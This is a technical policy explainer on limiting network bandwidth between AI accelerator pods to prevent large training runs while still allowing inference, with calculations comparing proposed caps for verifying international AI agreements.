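# Limiting network bandwidth between existing AI chips to prevent large training runs

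## How AI accelerators are connected and why large training runs depend on it

Some proposals would limit the network bandwidth between AI chips to prevent the training of large new AI models while still letting the chips run existing models. These chips, called accelerators, are processors built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly. Answering users' requests with a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per request and far less traffic between groups of chips. The proposals would divide a data center's accelerators into pods, which are groups with fast internal links and a restricted link to everything outside. A bandwidth cap would limit how much data can cross a pod's boundary each second.

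Limiting network bandwidth is meant to assure a government or treaty partner that the other side is not training a new large model, without shutting down services that people already use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training but preserve access to current AI applications. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest checking compliance at the fast links between accelerators, because frontier training requires them. They focus mostly on security functions inside the hardware, and new functions take a long time to reach production. A cap on the network around the chips could apply to chips already installed. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading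 AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). State lawmakers also called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### From a chip's memory to the wider network

Data moves fastest close to the chip. In NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU reads its own memory at 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), based on the totals NVIDIA lists for the rack. Scale-up links, which connect accelerators within one server or rack, are slower than memory but still very fast. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, gives each GPU 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth to the other 71.

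Data leaves the rack through a network interface card (NIC), which sends it over scale-out links. These are InfiniBand or Ethernet connections that run through switches. Each GPU gets 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) over these links. Vendors rate network equipment in bits and memory in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 800 Gb/s is 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

NVIDIA's 1,800 GB/s figure for NVLink adds the two directions together, while the NIC's 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) is a one-way rate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists the same NVLink connection at 900 GB/s. One-way bandwidth therefore drops ninefold at the rack's edge, from 900 GB/s to 100 GB/s, rather than the eighteenfold that NVIDIA's figure would suggest.

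The table lists one-way figures for three generations of chip. The memory and NVLink figures for the H100, the oldest, come from a datasheet that Cisco hosts, and its network figure comes from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). NVIDIA counts network traffic in both directions for Vera Rubin, the newest, so the table halves that figure too.

| Bandwidth per accelerator | H100 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
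|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up link, one way | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| Scale-out link, one way | 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s) | 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s) | 225 GB/s (1,800 Gb/s) |

Few operators pay for full-speed links across an entire large cluster. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, divided into eight islands, where the network between islands runs at a seventh of the speed of the network inside them. With H100-class links, each GPU would have about 7 GB/s between islands. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an Ethernet network across each of its Fairwater data centers, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and a dedicated optical network that joins the sites because the largest training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Commercial training therefore already works with slower links between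 large groups of chips, and a cap would make those links much slower still.

Data can also leave a rack without going through the NICs. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a reference design for the GB300 rack in which traffic between GPUs in different racks goes through the NICs, but storage and outside traffic goes through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that works independently of the server. There is one DPU for every four GPUs, and each DPU handles up to 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). Management traffic has its own 1 Gb/s ports. A cap on the NICs alone would not limit the DPUs or the management ports.

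### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts text well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single training step. In the forward pass, the accelerators run text through the model's layers to produce predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors in those predictions to compute how each parameter contributed to them. The result is the gradient, a list of corrections about as large as the model.

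Each training step usually processes a batch of one to ten million tokens (words or fragments of words). Because the batch is so large, operators train several copies of the model at once, each on its own share. Before updating their parameters, the copies combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every copy the same total, so they all make the same update.

For large gradients the usual method is a ring. Each of N participants cuts its gradient into N pieces. The pieces travel around the ring, and each participant adds its own numbers to whatever arrives, until everyone holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then go around once more so that everyone has all of them. If the gradient is M bytes, each participant sends

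2 × (N − 1)/N × M bytes

per step, which approaches 2M as the ring grows. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, works this out for a model of 70 billion parameters on eight devices. At two bytes per value the gradient is 140 GB, and each device sends 245 GB in every step. A GB300's scale-out link would need about two and a half seconds for that, and its scale-up link under 0.3 seconds.

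Less than this has to cross a pod's boundary, at least per chip. Patel and Nishball explain how clusters with slow links between islands arrange the exchange. The accelerators in each island first add up their gradients locally, so that each chip holds one slice of the island's sum. The islands then combine matching slices over the slow network, and each island shares out the result internally. Put the number of pods in place of N in the formula, and a 70-billion-parameter model sends at most 280 GB out of each pod per step, whether the pod has eight chips or eight hundred. (This assumes that every pod holds at least one whole copy of the model.)

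The traffic is also uneven. Avesani and colleagues, drawing on studies of production clusters, describe short bursts that can come close to a link's full speed, separated by periods of little or no traffic while the chips compute. The average over a training step is well below the peak, so a limit on average traffic would have a different effect from a limit on peak traffic. Because all copies of the model update together, one slow connection delays the whole run.

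### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, several copies of a model train on different data and combine their gradients. The copies communicate only once per step, but they exchange a lot of data each time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center, and that newer low-communication methods let the copies synchronize far less often.

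Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links of any form of parallelism because it splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several accelerators, which must then merge their partial results several times per layer. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, a small model of 128 million parameters runs on eight GPUs. Tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce of 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, while data parallelism requires one all-reduce of 256 MB per step. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of network congestion in shared clusters, reports that standard practice is to keep tensor parallelism within a single server.

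Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a consecutive group of the model's layers. Each machine exchanges data only with its neighbors, sending intermediate results to the next machine in the forward pass and gradients for those results to the previous machine in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a router picks a few of them for each token. It places the experts on different accelerators, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back, in two exchanges that involve all the accelerators in the group. *HybridEP* (2025), which proposes a way to extend expert parallelism across data centers, reports that the method has been used almost entirely on high-performance networks because it sends so much data so often.

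Large runs combine these methods and match each one to a level of the hierarchy. In the arrangement Patel and Nishball describe, tensor parallelism runs within a server, pipeline parallelism within an island, and data parallelism between islands, because they rank data-parallel traffic as the lightest. *MonkeyTree* instead treats pipeline traffic as lighter, and small enough to leave out of its placement calculations. Which is lighter depends on the run, because data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters, while pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens processed and the width of the layers. A developer facing a capped boundary would most likely try to send either data-parallel or pipeline traffic across it and keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the pod.

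### Training state, and why one pod is not enough

Memory is the other reason to spread a model over many chips. To train a model, the accelerators must hold its training state: the parameters, the gradient, and running values that the optimizer (the update rule) keeps for each parameter. Mehta counts 16 bytes per parameter under a common scheme:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
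- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for the optimizer's values

A 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1,120 GB for training, eight times the 140 GB its parameters occupy. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the precise copy and gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB. Neither figure includes the intermediate results the backward pass needs. With those included, Avesani and colleagues put the total at four to ten times the size of the model.

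Inference needs the parameters and some working memory for each request, so this model could run on a single GB300 GPU, which has 278 GB of usable memory. Training it would take at least five, unless some of the training state were stored elsewhere. Operators can split the state so that each chip stores only a part, but the chips then have to send more data to each other. In Mehta's eight-device example, full splitting cuts the memory each device needs from 1,120 GB to 140 GB and raises the data it sends per step from 245 GB to 368 GB.

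However, memory alone would not force a developer to use more than one pod. A GB300 rack has 20 TB of GPU memory, and the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 16 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. *MegaTrain* even describes training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU.

Time is the harder limit. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each GB300 GPU. Patel and Nishball found that developers achieved at most about 35 percent of the theoretical peak on H100s at that precision. If the same share holds for the newer chips, one rack would need about 25 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finishing in 100 days would take more than 90 racks, or some 6,600 GPUs, all working on the same model, and a bandwidth cap exploits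 this dependence on connections between racks.

### One inference request

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how inference systems manage memory, describes the two phases of an inference request: prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, which it reads again for each new token. Decode therefore relies heavily on the chip's own memory, the innermost level of the hierarchy.

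Serving a large model still takes several accelerators with fast links between them. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a performance model for training and inference clusters, describes inference as largely reusing the communication patterns of the forward pass, so tensor and expert parallelism generate traffic during inference too. But inference has no backward pass and computes no gradients, so it needs no all-reduce between copies of the model. Two pods that serve the same model to different users therefore need to exchange almost no data. If a pod is large enough to hold the model, the only traffic that must cross its boundary for each request is the prompt and the answer, which take a few bytes per token when both are text.

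Data centers often break this pattern by running prefill and decode on separate machines, because prefill is limited by computation and decode by memory (*HyPAIC*, 2026). The KV cache then has to move between the machines, and it is much larger than the text. *NetKV* (2026) calculates a cache size of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B. At that size, a 10,000-token prompt, perhaps 50 kilobytes of text, produces a cache of more than 3 GB. *Lynx* (2026), which proposes compressing these transfers, gives the example of a 23.5 GB cache that takes roughly two seconds to send at 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s).

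An operator under a cap could keep both phases inside one pod so that the cache never leaves it, but would then have less freedom in assigning machines. Loading a model onto a pod also moves a lot of data, 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only once per deployment, whereas ordinary data-parallel training sends at least that much out of every pod at every step.

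## What has been proposed and where the limit would be installed

The restricted pod began as a design for new chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the "Fixed Set", a group of chips that the manufacturer would set up to exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything else. A buyer could run each group at full speed but would struggle to combine many groups into a training cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same arrangement as a "compute cap" and presents it as a narrower alternative to restricting access to AI chips in general. It leaves the right bandwidth limit to further research and notes that a limit might hinder other work.

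A limit built into the chips could become a condition of sale. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, specify the conditions under which its restrictions apply instead of banning sales to dozens of countries outright. Chips that work well only in small groups would be good candidates for lighter restrictions.

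O'Gara and colleagues distinguish the fixed set from an "adjustable cap". In a fixed set, each chip may connect only to the other members of its pod. A hardware root of trust, a component the rest of the system relies on for its security checks, would confirm that the connections are intact. The chips would stop working if someone altered their firmware or attached another chip. An adjustable cap has no predefined pod. Each chip carries a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data with them. The cap limits the number of chips or the total bandwidth, and only a trusted party, such as a regulator, could change it.

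An adjustable cap would let a regulator set different limits for different operators. It would probably also make repairs easier, since chips in large clusters fail often, and a fixed set of chips would need a secure way to add replacements. However, anyone who could forge the regulator's instructions could raise the cap.

Either design could work by encrypting everything a chip sends and giving the decryption keys only to an approved group. NVIDIA's H100 can already encrypt its traffic over PCIe, the connection to the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues think that NVLink would need its own encryption hardware, which would mean waiting for new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a built-in limit would take three to five years and a version that uses networking equipment would take one to two.

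### Moving the limit from the chips to the network

Scher and Thiergart's own version leaves the chips unmodified and restricts the connections between them. In their example, a pod has 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of its Llama 3.1 405B model during most of its initial training. The best models of the time needed only around ten chips for inference, but larger groups can serve them more efficiently. A device at the pod's boundary would have a physical switch that allows either a very low data rate, such as 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or a normal one, such as 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without access to the operator's code, models or data.

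The fast setting lets pods load a new model when they occasionally need to. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed periodically, such as once every 48 hours. They leave the details to future work. These matter because a window just long enough to load that model (about 810 GB) would carry nearly 40 times as much data as the slow setting passes in 48 hours, and pods that were secretly training together could use it to exchange updates. One remedy would be to allow full speed only for incoming data, since they already propose separate limits for each direction. A pod could then load a model but could not send its gradients out at full speed.

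The networking version is also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, because operators could adjust the limits as training methods change, and states might sign more readily if they could leave without replacing their chips. But a government that changed its mind could also restore the fast links. A limit that had to last for decades would need to be harder to reverse, though in that time a determined state might also build its own unregulated chips.

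*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines bandwidth limits with audits, cable inspections, cameras, tamper-resistant enclosures and logs of which chips communicated. It predicts only modest, short-lived benefits, because a developer could split a large training run into pieces that each stay within the limit. The strength of that objection depends on how well the pieces can be combined afterwards, which still requires sending data across the bandwidth-limited boundary.

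### Five ways to limit existing equipment

Scher and Thiergart's switch is one of several ways to restrict the links around installed chips. The options differ in what the verifier (the party that checks compliance) has to trust. The prover is the party that operates the chips and has to show compliance. The table starts with the option that changes the data center least.

| Option | What it covers | What the verifier has to trust | Reports or blocks |
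|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Connections and traffic across the cluster | The prover's machines and their logs | Reports |
| Rate limits in existing switches | Traffic through chosen ports | The switch's firmware and its administrators | Blocks |
| Replacement NICs or DPUs | Traffic through each card | The card, its firmware and its keys | Blocks |
| Inline traffic shaper | Traffic on a cable that leaves the pod | The device and its seals | Blocks |
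| Removal of fast cables | Whole connections | Inspectors and cameras | Blocks |

Operators already run software that shows how their chips are connected. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA products: NCCL, which handles communication between GPUs; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which monitors the GPUs in a cluster. This software may be the easiest way for a cooperative operator to demonstrate compliance, but it is weak evidence when the operator is uncooperative, because the operator controls the machines that produce the logs. Clusters also differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, so a regulator could not rely on one program to cover them all.

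Data center switches commonly let an administrator limit the rate on a port, so the hardware for a cap may already be in place. The limit would go on the ports that lead out of a pod, and the ports inside it would keep their full speed. But an administrator can change the limit in seconds, so the verifier would have to control access to the switch and trust its firmware. A switch also has information only about the devices directly attached to it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so someone would have to establish separately which ports lead out of the pod, for example by following the cables. The limit could also slow other work that shares the same switches.

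Replacing the network cards would put the limit in each server. A DPU suits this better than an ordinary NIC, because a verifier who held the keys to its processor could prevent the server from changing the limit. How well a cap on the cards works depends on how the pod is built. In a GB300 rack, it would not slow traffic inside the rack, which runs over NVLink. A pod of 128 H100s consists of 16 servers with eight GPUs each, and the servers exchange data through their NICs, so a simple cap would slow the pod's internal traffic as much as its external traffic. To avoid this, the cards would have to apply the limit by destination, or the cap would have to move to the switches above them.

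The cards would also have to share one limit. In a rack limited to 1 Mb/s in total, 72 GPU connections and the DPUs would have to split that bandwidth. It would be simpler to disconnect most of these links and put a single limit on the rest.

An inline traffic shaper, a separate device on the cable that leaves the pod, could provide that limit. Scher and Thiergart's two-speed switch would be one. A shaper does only one thing, so both sides could examine it more easily than a full network switch or a server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could come to trust monitoring devices in each other's data centers, and most of its measures would also suit a shaper. The states would agree on one simple, open design. The prover would scan the devices and take a random sample apart to check for hidden functions that could be used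 for espionage or sabotage. To guard against tampering by the prover, the verifier would rely on a trusted supply chain and inspect the seals on a random sample.

Removing cables requires the least trust in electronics, because an inspector or a camera can confirm that a socket is empty. Scher and Thiergart think plugging and unplugging cables would work, but perhaps not in the long term. Some connection has to remain for prompts and answers, and even ordinary Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit. An operator could therefore remove most of the links but would still need a device to limit the last one.

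Monitoring software doesn't interfere with anything, but someone has to notice a violation in its reports and act before the training run is finished. A block takes effect automatically, but it will also disrupt legitimate services if the limit is too low. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a similar distinction between enforcement proposals. It groups inspectors, cameras and off-chip monitoring as ways to catch prohibited work while it runs, and puts bandwidth limits among the controls that restrict what the hardware can do. An operator could use both monitoring and blocking, since a device that limits traffic can also report how much it has let through.

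### Why the smallest pod is a server or a rack

All of these devices sit on scale-out links, where they are much easier to install than on scale-up links. In their analysis of devices that record network traffic, Baker and colleagues explain that intercepting traffic between individual chips would require engineers to replace or modify NVLink, which is proprietary and very fast. Connections between servers are slower, follow more open specifications and use more modular parts. A device that limits traffic has to be inserted at the same points, so the same obstacles apply. A rack's NVLink wiring is also built into the rack, so there is no loose cable to unplug or run through a shaper.

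The smallest practical pod is therefore the largest group of chips that share built-in scale-up links, which is eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in a GB300 rack. Smaller pods would require changes inside the equipment, which rules out some uses of the idea, at least as a simple retrofit. For example, Scher and Thiergart mention four-chip pods as a way to prevent inference on very large models as well as training. Creating them in an eight-GPU server would require cutting or disabling NVLink connections.

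The minimum also grows as manufacturers connect more chips directly. A GB300 rack has about twice as much GPU memory as the 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example. A cheater would need to link fewer of these larger pods to carry out a large training run. An agreement that defined a pod only by its number of chips would allow more powerful pods with each new generation of chips, so a limit on total computing power or memory would stay effective for longer.

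A limit around the whole pod prevents a workaround that a limit on the chips' own links could allow. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could bypass restricted chip-to-chip links by sending data over PCIe to the server's main processor and then on to other chips. This would be slower than NVLink but might still be fast enough to help. If the cap covers every connection that leaves the pod, it doesn't matter how data travels inside it. The verifier then has to find all of those connections, which is more a matter of inspection than of chip design.

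### Caps and network taps

A bandwidth cap limits only the volume of traffic, while a network tap copies the traffic so that someone can check its content. Both could be installed on the same cable, but they provide different evidence and require the party being checked to reveal very different amounts of information.

In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, taps would record random samples of the data entering or leaving the chips, including kernels, the small programs the chips run. The verifier would re-run some of these kernels on hardware that both sides trust, to confirm that they do what the verifier thinks they do. The verifier would then analyze the samples to determine whether the cluster ran the workload the prover declared and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this analysis an unsolved problem.

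At 100 GB/s, a single tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so the protocol relies on sampling or on processing the data as it arrives. If the chips encrypt what they send, a tap records nothing readable unless the prover shares the keys or turns the encryption off.

A cap works equally well on encrypted traffic and does not require the prover to disclose any data. But it cannot distinguish gradients from other large files. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a limit sized for text could prevent a pod from generating images, audio or video. They suggest confining many pods to text and overseeing more closely those that handle larger files. A cap also does not reveal what happens inside a pod, where an operator could train a small model or modify an existing one without sending anything unusual across the boundary.

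Combining the two would make tapping much easier. With a cap of 1 Mb/s, a pod's outgoing traffic would take about three months to fill the same 1 TB drive, so a verifier could keep all of it instead of a sample. But a tap at the pod's boundary would miss the traffic between chips inside the pod, which the strongest taps that Baker and colleagues consider would record.

A related proposal would move both functions closer to the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip, possibly inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart write that the processor could encrypt a chip's outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared workload. They thought developers could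 design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would take far more new hardware than a bandwidth cap, because every chip or server would need its own processor and enclosure.

### How a cap fits into a verification system

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the prover's declared workloads are accurate, that the declared models, data and code meet the rules, that known data centers do no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

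- security features in AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Bandwidth caps are not one of the layers. A cap would mainly help with the third task, by making it harder to use known data centers for a large undeclared training run. The closest thing in their scheme is workload classification, which uses high-level measurements to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. They treat it as a supplement because it is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. Scher and Thiergart also count bandwidth limits as a form of workload classification, but describe them as especially promising.

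Much of this difference arises because the two groups want to verify different rules. Scher and Thiergart ask how a country could show that its known chips are not being used for a large training run, which a cap directly addresses. Baker and colleagues want to verify a wider range of rules, such as a requirement that new models pass safety tests before release. A cap provides no evidence about which model a pod is running or how that model performed in a test. Baker and colleagues also urge caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. That advice would apply to an adjustable cap, because whoever controlled the setting could disrupt another country's AI services.

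Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) discuss hardware configurations for "fixed set" policies in an appendix to *Verification for International AI Governance*, but their main proposal does not depend on them. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency, so their system cannot rely on slow links alone. One scheme they describe would instead install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and send sensitive checks to a separate facility that both sides have verified. They estimate that a crash program could cover a small number of important data centers in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. If those estimates are right, a bandwidth cap would not necessarily be ready much sooner than a system that could verify far more. A cap would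 still need simpler equipment and leave fewer research problems to solve.

Harack and colleagues' discussion of inspectors is more favorable to a cap. They expect that a person walking through a data center would learn little beyond its layout, its hardware inventory and the connections between machines. An inspector checking a bandwidth cap would need to see those connections. But the world has millions of AI chips, so frequent full inspections would be infeasible. They recommend a full check at the start, followed by smaller ones after maintenance, at random or when the verifier asks for one.

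Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Five of them, including the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, contain limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives). All five need other measures to find the chips, because a cap on declared data centers would not slow a training run in an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous models come to need less computing power, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

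## Calculations of how low a limit must be

A bandwidth cap has to be high enough for the inference that an agreement permits and low enough to make a large training run impractical. Two short formulas give the traffic on each side:

inference traffic = tokens per second × bytes per token

training traffic = gradient bytes per step ÷ seconds per step

The cap should be no lower than the bandwidth that inference uses, because a lower cap would slow permitted services. It should also be below the bandwidth used by a training run that synchronizes copies of the model at every step, because a higher cap would barely slow the run. The more the parties want to slow training, the lower the cap should be within this range.

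### One model, both bounds

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate both rates for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, its gradient is 1.34 TB. They assume each training step takes 10 seconds, a round number for illustration, since real step times vary widely. Each pod would then have to send an average of 134 GB/s and receive data at the same rate.

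The inference estimate is for a pod of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, which is at the high end of what SemiAnalysis has measured for this model. At two bytes per token, the pod's text traffic is 1.44 MB/s. By this estimate, training needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

The training formula counts only gradients, so it applies only when each pod can hold a complete copy of the model. Training a larger model would also require sending intermediate results across the pod boundary. At 16 bytes per parameter, R1's training state would take 10.7 TB, which is less than the 13.8 TB of accelerator memory that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists for NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack.

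Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses the same arithmetic to calculate how much bandwidth a developer needs to avoid losing time. It allows synchronization to take at most 5 percent as long as the computation. By that standard, R1's gradient would have to cross the boundary in half a second, which requires 2.7 TB/s. Epoch AI counts 3.6 TB/s of outside network capacity on a GB200 rack, so an uncapped rack could send the gradient that fast.

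### From transfer time to slowdown

The slowdown factor is how many times more chip-hours a run needs under the cap than on the same chips without it. If the chips wait while the gradient crosses the boundary, each step takes the computing time plus the transfer time:

slowdown = 1 + G ÷ (B × T)

Here G is the size of the gradient, B is the cap and T is the uncapped step time. At 125 MB/s, sending R1's gradient takes 3 hours, which slows a 10-second step about 1,070-fold. At 1 MB/s, sending it takes 15.5 days, and the slowdown is about 134,000-fold.

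DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens to train V3, the base model for R1, according to Epoch AI. At that batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 240,000 steps. If each step takes 10 seconds without a cap, the run would last 28 days. It would last about 80 years with a cap of 125 MB/s and about 10,000 years with a cap of 1 MB/s. Overlapping computation with communication would hardly help, because at 125 MB/s it would save at most 10 seconds of each 3-hour step.

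These figures assume that each pod sends its gradient once and receives the average once. That works if a central server with a very fast connection collects the gradients and returns the average. A ring all-reduce needs no such server but nearly doubles the traffic, so a synchronization would take about 6 hours at 125 MB/s or 31 days at 1 MB/s. The times would double again if the cap applied to both directions combined rather than to each separately.

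Other omissions make the cap look stronger than it is. Storing gradients in 8 bits would halve the transfer time, and low-communication training can cut the traffic much further. The slowdowns above are for an operator who does not adapt.

An operator could also use pipeline parallelism between pods, with each pod holding a group of the model's layers. Scher and Thiergart consider a case with 128 pods. They assume 10 KB of intermediate results per token, so a cap of 125 KB/s would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. But they find that pipeline traffic could be as little as 1,000 times inference traffic. That ratio is much smaller than the one for gradients, so a cap based only on gradient traffic could be too high to prevent this kind of training.

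### The 100-fold target

Scher and Thiergart want a cap that makes a large run take about 100 times longer, a figure they give as an example of a prohibitive slowdown but do not derive. A cap of about 1.35 GB/s would slow training that much for an operator who trains R1 without adapting to the cap. That is more than 900 times the bandwidth the pod needs for text, so the parties could choose a cap from the wide range between the two.

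Scher and Thiergart compare training and inference traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. The model's gradient is about 810 GB and Meta's step time was about 6.2 seconds, so training needs 131 GB/s per pod. For inference, they scale up Meta's published results to 40,000 tokens per second on 128 GPUs. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to identify any entry in the model's 128,000-token vocabulary, so the pod needs 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but most of that gap disappears if the operator adapts.

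They then suppose that an evader could send 100 times less data per synchronization and synchronize 100 times less often, which would cut the bandwidth needed for training 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s. Slowing training by the target factor of 100 would then require a limit of 131 KB/s, and they suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. That cap is only about 1.5 times what inference needs. They call the 10,000-fold allowance rough and a large source of error.

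The same steps don't produce a workable cap for R1. With the allowance, training traffic falls from 134 GB/s to 13.4 MB/s, so a 100-fold slowdown requires a cap of 134 KB/s, less than a tenth of the 1.44 MB/s the pod needs for text. A cap of 1.44 MB/s would slow training only about ninefold.

The two examples have almost the same training traffic, but the R1 pod handles 18 times as many tokens with fewer chips, probably in part because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and so needs less computation per token. Faster chips and software would also narrow the gap between training and inference traffic by raising inference traffic. Faster chips would shorten training steps too, but the calculation omits this effect because it fixes the step at 10 seconds.

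Compressing the text could bring the R1 pod under the 134 KB/s cap. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably be compressed to less than one bit each, and at one bit per token the pod would need 90 KB/s. Ordinary file compression does not get close to one bit per token, so the operator would probably need a language model at each end of the link to compress and decompress the text.

### Limits that authors have suggested

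*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification-tool company Lucid Computing, suggests a much higher cap. The table compares the suggested caps. Its last two columns apply each cap to a pod that holds all of R1 and synchronizes without adapting.

| Source | Chips behind the cap | Cap | Cap per chip | One R1 synchronization | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | 1 KB/s | 124 days | 1.1 million-fold |
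| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 500 KB/s | 15.5 days | 134,000-fold |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) | 1.7 MB/s | 3 hours | 1,070-fold |

The caps differ a thousandfold, partly because they apply to different numbers of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a prototype on two servers with two GPUs each and chose a cap of 1 MB/s mostly by looking at graphs of the traffic. Per chip, their figure is much closer to Lucid Computing's than to Scher and Thiergart's. If a verifier applied the 1 MB/s cap unchanged to the 72-GPU pod in the R1 example, the pod could serve only about 70 percent of its text traffic.

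Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that negotiations over an actual limit start at 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) between servers. An operator who could show that its inference needs more would get a higher limit. This seems more practical than a single limit for everyone, but each exception would give the operator more bandwidth for hidden training.

Lucid Computing bases its cap on the most traffic a pod could legitimately need, which it calculates in an appendix generated with Anthropic's Claude. The calculation assumes a GB200 rack serving a model with six trillion parameters, the company's estimate of Claude Fable's size. The rack has enough computing power to read about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, close to the R1 estimate. Encryption, formatting and repeated requests could raise this to 5 or 6 MB/s, and requests full of images could raise it to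 30 to 60 MB/s. The final cap of 125 MB/s is at least twice that.

Lucid Computing can accept such a high cap because it aims to stop evaders from training a model of 60 trillion parameters, which is ten times the size of the model the pods serve and far too large for one pod. It estimates that the cap would slow that run at least 350-fold. An R1-sized model, by contrast, fits in one pod. If Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold allowance is realistic, training an R1-sized model across pods would need only 13.4 MB/s, and Lucid Computing's cap would not slow the run.

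In Lucid Computing's model, the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap. Raising the cap to 10 Gb/s (1.25 GB/s) would cut the estimated slowdown from 350-fold to 35-fold. A text-only pod could work with about 6 MB/s, and a cap that low would raise the estimate about twentyfold.

### The 25 Gbit/s figure in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also gives a bandwidth figure, but uses it to help define a cluster, not to cap bandwidth. The draft agreement requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where the parties can monitor it. Article II counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s), or if they are networked to work on the same task.

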